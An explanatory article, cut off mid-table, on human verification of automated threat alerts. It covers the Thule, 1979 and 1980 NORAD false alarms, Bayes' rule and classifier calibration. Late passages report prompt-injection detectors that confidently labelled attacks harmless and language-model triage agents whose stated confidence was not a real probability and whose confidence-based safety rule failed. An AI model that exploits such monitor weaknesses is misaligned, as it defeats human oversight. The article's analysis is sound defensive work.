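# Human Verification of Automated Threat Alerts

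## What an automated threat alert is and what can make it false

An automated threat alert is a machine's report that its sensor data indicate an attack. Such alerts come from missile-warning radars and satellites, air-defence systems on ships and on land, software that monitors computer networks, and cameras and microphones that detect guns and gunshots. In most of these systems, a person has to confirm or reject the alert, often within minutes, before anyone does something irreversible. The alert reaches that person through a long chain of equipment, and an error can enter at any point in it.

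### The Thule alarm of 1960

On 5 October 1960 the rising Moon caused a new radar station at Thule, in north-west Greenland, to report a Soviet missile attack. Thule was the first of three stations in the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), which the United States built to detect intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) at least 15 minutes before they landed. Its alerts went to the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian headquarters in Colorado Springs. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, Ray's official study for the US Air Force's Air Defense Command, records an alarm of level five, the highest on the scale at the time.

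The station's search radars sent out two flat fans of radio pulses, one at 3.5 degrees above the horizon and one at 7 degrees. The Moon crossed the lower fan and then the upper, as a climbing missile would. Its echoes took 2.6 seconds to return, according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, a profile of the engineer Brainerd Holmes, but on the screens they looked just like echoes from much nearer missiles. A pulse radar measures distance by timing the echo, and a target at the limit of this radar's range (about 2,500 nautical miles) returns one in roughly 0.03 seconds. By the time the Moon's echo arrived, the transmitter had sent many more pulses. If the equipment timed the echo from one of those, the Moon could appear to be at missile range.

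NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computer never predicted where a missile would land. Ray gives only that reason, but his timings also show that the Moon moved too slowly to be a missile. It took 20 minutes to get from the lower fan to the upper one, while planners put the whole flight of an ICBM at 33 to 46 minutes.

The station was also unfinished. It had reached its initial operating date four days earlier, but the Air Force did not declare it operable, even in manual mode, until 31 December. A spending limit had removed the tracking radars, which were partly meant to reduce false alarms, from the first phase of construction. Thule got its first tracking radar in July 1961. In 1957 the Air Force had required a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but it seems nobody had thought of the Moon. Wright (2015) concludes in *The Moon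 and Nuclear War* that some faults appear only when a system is in use.

Wright also repeats the familiar claim that the warning came with 99.9 per cent certainty. The same number appears in Energy Skeptic's *New Yorker review of Eric Schlosser's "Command and Control"*, a repost of a 2013 article by Louis Menand. Ray worked from the command's periodic histories and the contractor's final report, and his account gives only the alarm level, with no percentage. The figure may have begun as someone's gloss on "level five", but this is a guess. Unless a document from the time is found that contains the number, the most anyone can safely claim is that the warning came at "the highest alarm level".

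The supposed attack also became larger in later accounts. In *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U. S. Bombers to Runways*, a newspaper article from a little over a year after the event, the false signal was of a single ICBM. Menand describes a full-scale attack, and Wright a massive one. Accounts of the reaction differ too. Time describes a "frantic flap" with bombers poised on runways, whereas the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) describes an alarm that officers quickly understood to be false. Ray was writing for the command concerned and had some reason to make it look calm, but he names the specific observation that showed the alarm was false, which the dramatic versions don't.

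### From signal to decision

Every alert begins as a physical signal, such as a radio echo, the heat of a rocket motor, a burst of network traffic, light on a camera chip, or a bang. A sensor turns the signal into numbers. Processing strips out what the designers regard as noise and joins successive readings into a track, a clip or a session. Classification then attaches a label such as "missile" or "gun", usually with a measure of how well the data fit, and a threshold sets how good the fit must be before the system sends a message. The message goes to a display, where an operator reads it and passes an assessment to whoever has the authority to act.

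How much a person can see depends on where they sit along this path. In the US air-defence network of the late 1940s, according to *BUIC III System Analysis* (1968), a radar operator watched the echoes themselves. BMEWS put computers in between, "making microsecond decisions" in the words of RCA (1965), the contractor's handbook for its Thule staff. People at the site still had consoles that showed the returns. The computer used each object's position, course and speed to estimate a trajectory. Ray lists what Colorado Springs received: calculated launch and impact areas, the minutes until the next impact, a threat summary index, the condition of the stations, signs of jamming and the alarm level. An officer there who wanted to know what the echoes looked like had to ask somebody who could see them. According to Time, Holmes made the diagnosis this way, after listening to a description of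 the signals over the telephone at home in New Jersey.

Twenty years later the arrangement was more mixed, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators who investigated a run of false alarms. Infrared satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for missiles from submarines, fed four command posts directly. All the other sensors fed only NORAD, which analysed their data and passed on the results. So a duty officer at the Pentagon could compare two separate computations of a submarine-launched attack, but had only NORAD's conclusion when radar tracked an ICBM.

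Much smaller systems follow the same path. Air-defence systems on ships and on the ground track aircraft and missiles by radar, and their software and operators classify each track as friendly, hostile or unknown by its speed, height, course and replies to radio identification signals. A network intrusion detector gives an alert when traffic between computers matches a known attack or departs from the usual pattern. Camera-based gun detection searches video for a visible firearm and sends the suspect frame to a reviewer. Gunshot detection locates a sound by comparing when it reached each of several microphones, and classifies it as a shot or as something else, such as a firework.

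In the last three, machine learning now does much of the classifying, with software learning the rule from examples rather than an engineer writing it. This is the normal method for finding guns in video and a common one for sounds and unusual network traffic, though many intrusion detectors still rely on hand-written patterns. The missile-warning satellites that Hart and Goldwater described worked by comparing infrared signatures with those of earlier Soviet launches. It is hard to establish from public sources how far missile warning and air defence have since adopted learned classifiers. When an alert comes from a written rule, the person checking it can find out which condition the data met. A trained network typically supplies a label and a score, so the checker has to go back to the picture or recording to find out what it responded to.

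### Four outcomes, and two separate questions

There either is an attack or there isn't, and the system either gives an alert or stays silent:

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | True alert | False alarm |
| **No alert** | Miss | Correct silence |

The hit rate is the share of real attacks that trigger an alert. The false-alarm rate is how often the system gives alerts when there is no attack. This figure means little without its unit, which may be per case examined or per hour, day or year. For example, a camera system that examines ten frames a second and wrongly reports a gun in only one frame per million gives nearly one false alarm per camera per day.

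Designers set the threshold to trade one error against the other. Hart and Goldwater write that the infrared satellites had to be sensitive enough to miss no launch, but natural phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground gave similar readings. Duty officers therefore held 78 conferences in 1979, and 69 more in the first half of 1980, on detections that might have threatened North America. None of these detections was an attack. Because there were no attacks, nobody could measure the hit rate in live use. The 99 per cent detection rate that planners expected of BMEWS, for example, was a design estimate.

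The table sorts alerts by what is happening in the world, whatever the state of the equipment. A sensor in perfect order can give a false alarm. A broken one that reports missiles while real missiles happen to be in flight has, by this definition, given a true alert. (Hart and Goldwater worried about something close to this, namely whether controllers busy hunting for the source of stray data could have coped with a real attack arriving behind it.)

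Verification determines whether there is an attack. Deciding how to respond is a separate task, often done by someone else. According to *Defensive Watch* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, NORAD's command director handles US missile warnings by contacting the sensor sites and telling the other command posts whether a launch threatens North America. The people who receive that assessment decide on the response. A response can also begin before verification. On 3 June 1980, shortly after the first indication of an attack and before anyone had verified it, a controller at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, ordered crews to their aircraft to start engines. His instructions required this for any indication, and starting an engine is easy to undo. The Air Force later changed the instructions so that, under most conditions, the duty officer first compares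 NORAD's data with data received directly from the sensors.

### Six causes of a false alarm

A false alarm can come from a natural signal that the system misreads, a hardware or software fault, test data in the live channel, misinterpretation by a person or an AI, a real but harmless object, or deliberate deception. These causes enter the alert process at different points, and no single check catches them all.

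The Moon's radar echo at Thule and the sunlight on cloud tops that set off the Soviet alarm of 1983 were both natural signals. The sensor did receive the echo or flash, so its own record will show a real signal, though the record may also show features that fit no missile. The stronger check is an independent source, whose errors have different causes from those of the system that gave the alert. In the Thule case, an infrared satellite would have shown no launch, because the Moon reflects radar pulses but gives off nothing like the heat of a rocket motor.

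Faults are easiest to expose when they lie downstream of the sensor. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Investigators traced the error to a faulty integrated circuit in the equipment that formatted NORAD's results as messages. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a test message in which the number of missiles was normally zero, and the circuit was randomly replacing some zeros with 2s. NORAD staff had no display of what they were transmitting, so when SAC telephoned, they could only say that they had no sign of a launch. Tracing the alert back towards the sensors exposed the fault, because neither satellites nor radars had detected anything. It also helped that the false data made no sense as an attack and that different command posts were seeing different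 numbers. NORAD spokesmen told senators that computers or communications equipment might transmit something false two or three times a year.

A fault or interference at the sensor is harder to catch this way because the raw data are already wrong. Vehicles near the Thule reflectors, and signal generators that technicians used for maintenance, caused false reports soon after the Moon did. Those reports involved only one of the two fans, which gave NORAD's staff some reason to doubt them.

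Test data are more treacherous than a random fault, because somebody has designed them to look like an attack. On 9 November 1979 NORAD's displays showed a mass Soviet raid; ten fighters took off, and so did the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war. Press reports, based on Pentagon briefings, blamed a member of staff who had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls that a distortion: software that simulated an attack for a computer test had got into the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, and had been refused for lack of funds. Asking whether the attack looks plausible is a weak check against a good simulation. Asking the sensors is a strong one, since nothing in the simulation ever passed through them. (Kimball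 (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, gives simulation software as the cause of the alarm of 3 June 1980 as well, but the Senate investigation found the faulty circuit.)

In an error of interpretation, the data are sound but the label is wrong. For example, a classifier mistakes a phone in someone's hand for a pistol, or a reviewer glances at the same frame and makes the same mistake. People also make such errors without software. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2019) recalls that the Soviet air force mistakenly shot down a South Korean airliner in 1983. A fresh look at the raw image, recording or track, preferably by someone who has not yet seen the label, can expose the error.

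Comparing sensors works well against false alerts caused by the Moon, but not against those caused by harmless objects such as satellites. The object exists, so a second sensor will confirm it, and a third may too. Orbiting satellites and their fragments set off both fans at Thule and at the second BMEWS station in Alaska until engineers installed a modification in July 1961. In October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo detected a spent rocket body that was low and close to falling out of orbit, which was mistaken for a missile launch. The following March the Soviet navy fired four missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands as troop training, and one of them produced an unusual threat prediction, though there was no attack. In 1995 Russian radars picked up a large research rocket from Norway that resembled the start of an American strike. Checking such alerts means identifying the object, working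 out where it is going, and finding out whether anyone announced it or has it in a catalogue.

Deception is the only cause of false alerts that involves an opponent. An adversary can send false echoes to a radar, play a recorded gunshot near a microphone, or write network traffic that sets off an alert on one machine while the real intrusion proceeds on another. BMEWS planners were concerned enough about electronic interference to put signs of jamming on NORAD's display, and after tests in the summer of 1961 the Air Defense Command asked for ten countermeasures at an estimated cost of more than $40 million. Raw data may not reveal the deception, because the false signal did reach the sensor and a competent deceiver will make the attack look plausible. The person checking the alert then has to rely on sources the deceiver could not reach or did not think of. Unlike a false alert caused by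 the Moon, one caused by deception still needs investigation after it is found to be false, because someone had a reason to cause it.

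## How likely an alert is to be true before anyone checks it

When an alert arrives, nobody yet knows whether the Moon, a faulty circuit or an attack caused it. But before checking, a person can roughly estimate the probability that there is an attack, given the alert, from how often attacks happen and how often the system is wrong. This probability is called the positive predictive value. For rare attacks it is usually low, and often far lower than people expect from a system whose makers call it "99 per cent accurate".

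### Bayes' rule for alerts

Suppose a system examines N cases, such as network records, video frames or ten-minute periods of radar watch. A share b of them are attacks (the base rate). The system gives an alert for a share h of the attacks (the hit rate) and for a share f of the harmless cases (the false-alarm rate per case). It therefore gives N × b × h true alerts and N × (1 − b) × f false ones. The positive predictive value is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts, and N cancels out:

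positive predictive value = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

This is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easier to use in odds, which compare the chance that something is so with the chance that it isn't (a probability of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4). Dividing the true alerts by the false ones gives:

odds of an attack after the alert = odds before the alert × h/f

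The factor h/f is the alert's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an alert is if there is an attack than if there is none. This ratio depends on the detector, while the odds before the alert depend on how common attacks are where the detector is used.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, introduces Bayes' rule with a medical test that is right for 99 per cent of sick people and 99 per cent of healthy people. One person in 10,000 has the disease. The likelihood ratio is 99, so a positive result raises the odds of illness from 1:9,999 to 99:9,999, or about a 1 per cent chance. In a million people, the test finds 99 of the 100 who are sick but also gives a positive result to 9,999 healthy people, because the healthy group is about ten thousand times larger. People who conclude from "99 per cent accurate" that a patient who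 tests positive is almost certainly ill are ignoring the base rate, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy.

More than half of all alerts will be true only if the detector's likelihood ratio exceeds the odds against an attack. If one case in 50,000 is an attack, the ratio must be about 50,000 for half the alerts to be true.

### A million audit records a day

Axelsson applied the rule to a small computer network with a few tens of workstations and one security officer. The machines produced a million audit records a day, each a log entry of an action by a user or program. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records came from intrusions.

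If a detector flags all 20 of those records and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, it produces 20 true alerts and 10 false ones, so two-thirds of its alerts are true. At a more realistic hit rate of 0.7, it produces 14 true alerts and the same 10 false ones, so 58 per cent are true. If it wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2 per cent of its alerts are true, even with a perfect hit rate.

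The false-alarm rate matters much more here than the hit rate. Raising the hit rate from 0.7 to 1 increases the positive predictive value from 58 to 67 per cent, while cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold instead would increase it to 93 per cent. A lack of alerts looks reassuring however good or bad the detector is, because on this network even a broken detector that never gave an alert would be right about 99.998 per cent of the records.

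Axelsson admitted that his base rate was subjective. He also compared his target of one false alarm per 100,000 with published tests of real detectors. A few came close, but several had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times his target. At those rates, between about one in ten and one in a thousand alerts on his network would have been true.

People can rarely check this reasoning against real data, because those who have a detector's output seldom know which of its alerts were false. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) could check it in *Prevalence Determines Precision* because their detector looked for releases of US economic news, which governments put on record. It reported a release whenever the price of a stock-market future jumped. On Federal Reserve meeting dates, when there was always a real announcement, every detection was true. On the first Fridays of months, when 82 per cent of the candidate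 times were real, 91 per cent of detections were true. On ordinary business days, when about 10 per cent were real, 18.3 per cent of detections were true.

Averaging the results for the Fed meetings and the Fridays would have led to an expectation that 95.5 per cent of alerts on the ordinary days would be true. Bayes' rule predicted 17.7 per cent, though it had an advantage because it used the hit rate and base rate from the ordinary days themselves. The detector gave a false alarm for about 36 per cent of the times when nothing had happened. This rate could not have been measured from the Fed meetings, because they included no such times.

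Tests of intrusion detectors often have a milder form of the same defect. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) used 50,000 attacks and 50,000 harmless connections from each of its datasets, so it offers its figures for precision (another name for positive predictive value) only for comparing models. A detector with a hit rate of 99 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would have a precision of 99 per cent on such a test, but 0.2 per cent on Axelsson's network.

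The false-alarm rate can also be uncertain, because measuring it requires cases known to be harmless. *When "Benign" Is Unverified* (Chudasama, Palmieri and colleagues, 2026) examines software that searches snapshots of a computer's memory for signs of malware. A simple set of rules flagged every snapshot that the dataset's makers had labelled clean. Either the rules were giving false alarms or some of the "clean" machines were infected, and nobody had checked the machines. The researchers obtained a likelihood ratio of only 1.41, which would raise the probability of malware from a base rate of 1 per cent to 1.4 per cent.

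### One attack in a thousand years

Missile warning has no attacks to count, so any worked example has to use invented numbers. Suppose an attack happens on average once in 1,000 years, the system detects 95 per cent of attacks, and it gives one false alarm a year. Over 1,000 years it will give, on average, 0.95 true alerts and 1,000 false ones. The probability that any one alert is true is therefore 0.95 divided by 1,000.95, or just under 0.1 per cent.

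The alert is almost certainly false, but it still means an attack is far more likely than it was a moment ago. A year contains 52,560 ten-minute windows, so the chance that an attack begins in any particular one is about 1 in 53 million. After an alert it is about 1 in 1,050, which is roughly 50,000 times higher. That increase is a good reason for the duty officer to drop everything else and start checking, although the probability is still too low to justify launching anything.

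Calculating with odds gives the same result. The system gives a false alarm in one of every 52,560 ten-minute windows, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95 × 52,560, or about 50,000. This ratio depends on the window length (with one-minute windows it would be about 500,000), but the positive predictive value does not. So to interpret a likelihood ratio for a system that watches continuously, a reader needs to know what length of time was counted as one case.

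The base rate is a judgement that history only partly constrains. No country has attacked the United States with nuclear missiles in the 66 years since Thule began operating. The chance of so long a quiet period would be 94 per cent if attacks came at an average rate of one in 1,000 years, 52 per cent at one in 100 years, and about 0.1 per cent at one in 10 years. The record is therefore strong evidence against a long-run average of one in 10, but it provides little evidence for choosing between one in 100 and one in 1,000, so two sensible officers could differ by a factor of ten without either being able to prove the other wrong.

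The risk of attack also varies from day to day. Suppose that in a severe crisis it is 100 times higher, equivalent to one attack in 10 years. With the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, the probability that an alert is true rises from 0.1 per cent to 8.7 per cent. The table gives the probability for other combinations, all with a hit rate of 0.95.

| Average rate of attacks | Ten false alarms a year | One false alarm a year | One false alarm in ten years |
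|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 years | 0.0095% | 0.095% | 0.94% |
| One in 100 years | 0.095% | 0.94% | 8.7% |
| One in 10 years | 0.94% | 8.7% | 49% |

Even in the crisis, the odds are more than ten to one that the alert is false. But 8.7 per cent is a frightening probability for a nuclear attack, and an independent sensor that also reports missiles can multiply the odds of a real attack again.

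There are two easy ways to get the crisis figure wrong. An officer may raise the base rate because of the alert itself ("they must be planning something, look at the screen"), which counts the same evidence twice. The base rate has to be the one that the officer would have given a minute before the alert. It is also easy to assume that only the risk of attack has gone up. In a crisis, armed forces hold more exercises and move more ships and aircraft, and some of this activity will cause false alarms. If false alarms became ten times as frequent, the probability would fall back from 8.7 per cent to 0.94 per cent. (The ordinary false-alarm rate is an estimate as well, which operators should revise as experience accumulates.)

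### Why fewer misses mean more false alarms

The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as an alert. If the system in the example had reported an attack for each of the 78 detections that duty officers conferred about in 1979, the probability that an alert was true would have been about 0.001 per cent.

Signal detection theory describes what happens when designers move this line. A detector reduces its data to a score. Attacks score higher on average than harmless cases, but the two ranges overlap. In the simplest version of the theory, the scores for each form a bell curve, and both curves have the same width. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the threshold for giving an alert. The hit rate is the share of the attack curve above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the share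 of the harmless curve above it.

Lowering the criterion therefore puts more of both curves above it. A designer who wants fewer misses has to accept more false alarms or move the curves further apart with a better sensor or better processing.

Sensitivity follows from the two rates:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. In the missile-warning example, z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(1/52,560) is −4.12, so d′ is 5.76. The next table changes only the criterion, keeping sensitivity at that value and the attack rate at one in 1,000 years.

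| Criterion (standard deviations above the average harmless score) | Hit rate | False alarms | Probability that an alert is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 0.80 | One in 44 years | 3.4% |
| 4.1 | 0.95 | One a year | 0.095% |
| 3.4 | 0.99 | 15 a year | 0.006% |

Reducing misses from five in 100 attacks to one raises the number of false alarms from one a year to 15. If the system is instead set to give very few alerts, it misses one attack in five, and nearly all of its alerts are still false. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about software that flags people as suspects. If the software requires enough matching attributes, almost everyone it flags will be a real target, but it will flag almost nobody.

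Designers can choose the threshold based on the harm done by misses and false alarms, or on how many false alarms operators can tolerate. Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Evidence of Absence*, set a limit on false alarms for a microphone array that warns drivers about vehicles hidden behind a corner. They chose the lowest threshold that kept false alarms within that limit on recordings with no hazard. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach, which fixes the false-alarm rate and then maximizes hits at that rate.

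The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion. It starts at the corner where the system never gives an alert and ends at the corner where it always does. Random guessing gives a straight line between the corners, and the better the detector, the further its curve rises above that line. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case.

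The AUC can badly mislead people when attacks are rare. It covers every false-alarm rate from zero to one, but only the very lowest rates are useful to them. Axelsson had to plot his best detectors on an axis that stopped at a false-alarm rate of 0.0001. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), the major studies of tools that predict violence by defendants awaiting trial typically report the AUC and rarely report the positive predictive value at the threshold in use. Buyers of an alert system should ask for the hit rate and the false-alarm rate at the setting they will use.

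The bell curves are a convenient assumption, but they fit missile warning poorly in the cases that matter most. The best-known false alarms came from a simulated attack in 1979 and a faulty circuit in 1980, not from ordinary noise that crossed the threshold. Both looked to the operators exactly like a large number of missiles. Raising the threshold removes only borderline cases, so it would not have stopped either alarm.

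For alerts that do come from noise, the score is worth passing on, because an operator who sees only the word "attack" cannot tell a borderline alert from a very strong one. In the example, the likelihood ratio of 50,000 is an average over all alerts. On the bell-curve model, an alert that only just crosses the line has a ratio of about 1,250.

### When a confidence score is a probability

Learned classifiers usually produce a score between 0 and 1, which many displays show as a percentage. An operator who sees "gun, 90%" will naturally read this as a 90 per cent chance of a gun. This is correct only if the classifier is calibrated, which means that about 90 per cent of the cases with a score of about 0.9 really are guns.

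To measure calibration, evaluators group alerts by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its alerts that were real. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size. Suppose that 100 alerts have scores near 0.9 and 60 of them are real, while 300 alerts have scores near 0.2 and 60 of those are real. The gaps are 0.3 and zero, so the calibration error is 0.075. Despite this low overall error, 40% of the high-scoring alerts, which operators are most likely to act on, are false, when their scores imply that only about 10% would be.

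An average can hide poor results on the cases that matter. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) gives an extreme example from detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. One detector had a calibration error of 0.062 over all cases but 0.907 over the true attacks alone, meaning that it confidently labelled most attacks harmless. The figure for attacks combines poor calibration with failure to detect, but an operator would want to know about either.

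Developers can correct a badly calibrated score using cases whose correct labels they know. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to observed frequencies, while isotonic regression allows any curve that never goes down. Xu and Sankar used isotonic regression for their hidden-vehicle warning and got a calibration error of 0.034 on recordings kept out of the fitting.

It is less clear how much such corrections help people who triage alerts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) compared raw and calibrated scores on a standard intrusion-detection dataset. With one classifier, missed attacks fell from 27,400 to 77, while false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007. But the study also lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.09, on the assumption that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and a lower threshold reduces misses with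 or without calibration. It also simulated the analysts with fixed rules. The experiment demonstrates the effect of moving the threshold well, but it can't show what calibration adds.

A calibrated score also stops being a probability when the base rate changes. Suppose developers calibrated a classifier on data in which half the cases were attacks. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1, and because the prior odds were even, the likelihood ratio is 9. On a network where one case in 1,000 is an attack, the prior odds are 1 to 999, so the same score means odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9 per cent. Anyone who knows both base rates can make this correction with simple arithmetic, as long as attacks and harmless cases still look the way they did in the calibration data.

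*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) distinguishes prior probability shift, a change in how common each class is, from covariate shift, a change in the inputs themselves. New software on a network or winter light on a camera will change the inputs. Arithmetic can correct for prior probability shift, but covariate shift usually calls for new labelled examples.

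Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, followed a malware classifier for eleven months after its training. It still ranked files almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.9986 throughout, but a threshold meant to flag 0.1 per cent of harmless files flagged 0.35 per cent in one month and 0.62 per cent in another. A different classifier, which read the raw bytes of files, gave scores above 0.999 to 18 per cent of harmless programs built with tools absent from its training data. Even if every malicious file had also scored above 0.999, a score that high would have had a likelihood ratio below 6.

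Detectors can also miss attacks. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested detectors on traffic from a later period than their training data. The detectors still ranked attacks above harmless traffic fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.85. But with the threshold unchanged, they caught only 8 per cent of the attacks, and an operator would have noticed only a drop in alerts.

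Some security teams now use language models to sort alerts, and these models can write a confidence figure as part of the answer. That figure is generated text and may be unrelated to how often the model is right. Canale trained small models on examples that all gave a confidence of 0.9, and the models then gave 0.9 for every alert. A safety rule that let them close an alert only at 0.9 or above therefore did not prevent any closures. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) describe a triage system they built. The instructions to the model set the scale for its stated confidence, so that figure is not a measured probability either.

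Tsegai and colleagues also tested five common ways of getting a language model to investigate alerts. Of the 1,247 alerts in their sample, 225 came from attacks, and every method dismissed at least 40.4 per cent of those. Their figures imply that the best method raised only one false alarm among the 1,022 harmless alerts, which gives it a precision of about 99 per cent. That precision depends on attacks making up 18 per cent of the sample. If only one alert in 1,000 were real, the same error rates would give a precision of about 38 per cent. The true false-alarm rate could also easily be several times higher, because the estimate rests on a single false alarm.

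Calibration requires enough real attacks to compare the scores with. Chudasama and colleagues obtained a calibration error of 0.505 from eight cases, which is too few to support any claim. In the missile-warning example, the system gives about one alert a year and one alert in a thousand is true, so checking a stated probability of 0.1 per cent would take centuries. The operators have to estimate it from a false-alarm rate they can count, a hit rate from tests and simulations, and a base rate that someone has to judge.

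## Tracing the alert back to raw sensor data

In the missile-warning example, an alert raised the probability of an attack about 50,000-fold. But a faulty circuit or a test program puts missiles on the screen whether or not any are flying. Once a checker knows that an alert came from one of these, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of an attack falls back to the base rate. It doesn't fall to zero, because a real attack can start while somebody is tracing a fault. So the checker's first job is to find out whether the alert came from a sensor. This can take less than a minute with the right telephone line.

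### The first check as a procedure

The checker works backwards from the screen towards the sensor:

1. Call the people at the sensor and ask what their equipment has detected and whether it is working. The call should go over a line that doesn't pass through the computer that gave the alert. It is better to ask before describing the alert, so as not to suggest the answer. If nobody works at the sensor, open the raw record instead, such as the camera frame, the sound recording or the network traffic.
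2. Compare displays that should be showing the same data. If they differ, something between the sensor and at least one of the screens is faulty. If they agree, the checker has learned little, because one false message sent to four screens looks the same on all of them.
3. Find out whether anyone is running a test or an exercise, on which computer, and whether that computer has any connection to the live system. For this a duty officer needs a current list of tests and the number of somebody who can stop one.
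4. Check the time stamps and the message itself. An alert about something happening now should carry a recent observation time, and an old one may mean that the system is replaying a recording. An error-detecting code can reveal whether the message changed on its way.
5. Find out who or what wrote the conclusion. A radar receives an echo, and then a program, an analyst or a language model turns it into "missile". The checker needs to know which of them did so, and from what information.

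In 1980 the United States checked missile warnings in conference calls among four command posts: NORAD, SAC, the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's reserve post at Fort Ritchie, Maryland. Hart and Goldwater describe three levels of call. Duty officers held the first, the missile display conference, among themselves. A threat assessment conference brought in senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and started preliminary steps to protect forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

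Besides the 147 conferences on possible threats, duty officers held 1,544 routine ones in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980, when they averaged about 12 a day. Only four alarms in that year and a half reached the second level. One came from a radar that misread a falling rocket body, and another came from a real Soviet training launch. No sensor had detected anything in the other two, on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980.

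NORAD estimated that its equipment sent out false data two or three times a year. Nearly all of the 3,850 conferences concerned something a sensor had picked up or a change in the sensors' setup. False data from inside the system were therefore rare, but they caused half of the most serious alarms. This is probably because sensor noise tends to look like one or two doubtful missiles, while a simulation or a run of wrong digits can look like two thousand.

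### 9 November 1979

The simulated attack that reached NORAD's live displays that day was a mass raid, with more than 200 missiles coming from submarines alone. The National Security Archive puts the total at 1,400. The same attack appeared at SAC and the Pentagon, so it did not look like a local glitch, as Wright (2015) observes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. But NORAD's computer system had automatically sent the warning to both.

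Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the next few minutes in a secret report to President Carter, included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. An officer at the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference. Within sixty seconds, officers there and at SAC noticed that the reported attack did not match the data coming directly from the sensors. About the same time, NORAD's staff began to find inconsistencies. The infrared satellites were working normally and showed none of the launches. The radars were also working and had detected no submarine-launched missiles. The conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes, without calling in the president.

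The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counted from the appearance of the test data until NORAD was confident that there was no attack. The two figures may mark different moments, the conference's verdict and NORAD's formal one. (A heading in the National Security Archive's collection has NORAD concluding after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". This contradicts both accounts, and someone may simply have dropped a "no".)

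Sources also disagree about which forces reacted. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off. Kimball adds that US bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown had reason to be reassuring, but he was writing in secret to a president who could have checked, and he admitted that the fighters and command post had taken off, so his version seems safer to rely on.

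It was harder to find out what had gone wrong. According to the State Department's *National Security Policy*, a collection of documents from the period, Carter wrote on Brown's report that someone should have told him of the mistake immediately. A White House official called the report "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball" and complained that nobody could tell from it what had happened. After his command had investigated for four months, Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, admitted that the failure could not be reproduced. The failure involved a device called the Message Generator Recorder, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

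Brown had already assured Carter that it could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. A rule like this can prevent a repeat by the same route even if nobody understands the original fault, but only as long as people follow it. The separate test facility that NORAD had wanted all along was a more reliable fix, and it began operating in September 1980.

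### 3 and 6 June 1980

The next false data took a route that the new rule did not cover. On 28 May 1980, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the display at Fort Ritchie briefly showed 9,000. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, the false readings ended before anyone could react, but NORAD began looking for the cause. Six days later the fault came back and lasted half an hour.

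The table gives the main events of 3 June, timed in minutes from SAC's first false display. It mostly follows *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), which reconstructs the events from the declassified accounts.

| Minutes | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
| 2 | SAC's controller sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
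| 3 | NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything |
| About 4 | SAC's display had cleared; crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard |
| 6 | SAC's display showed 2,020 ICBMs |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer convened a missile display conference |
| 15 | NORAD assessed the data as false |
| 24 | The duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference |
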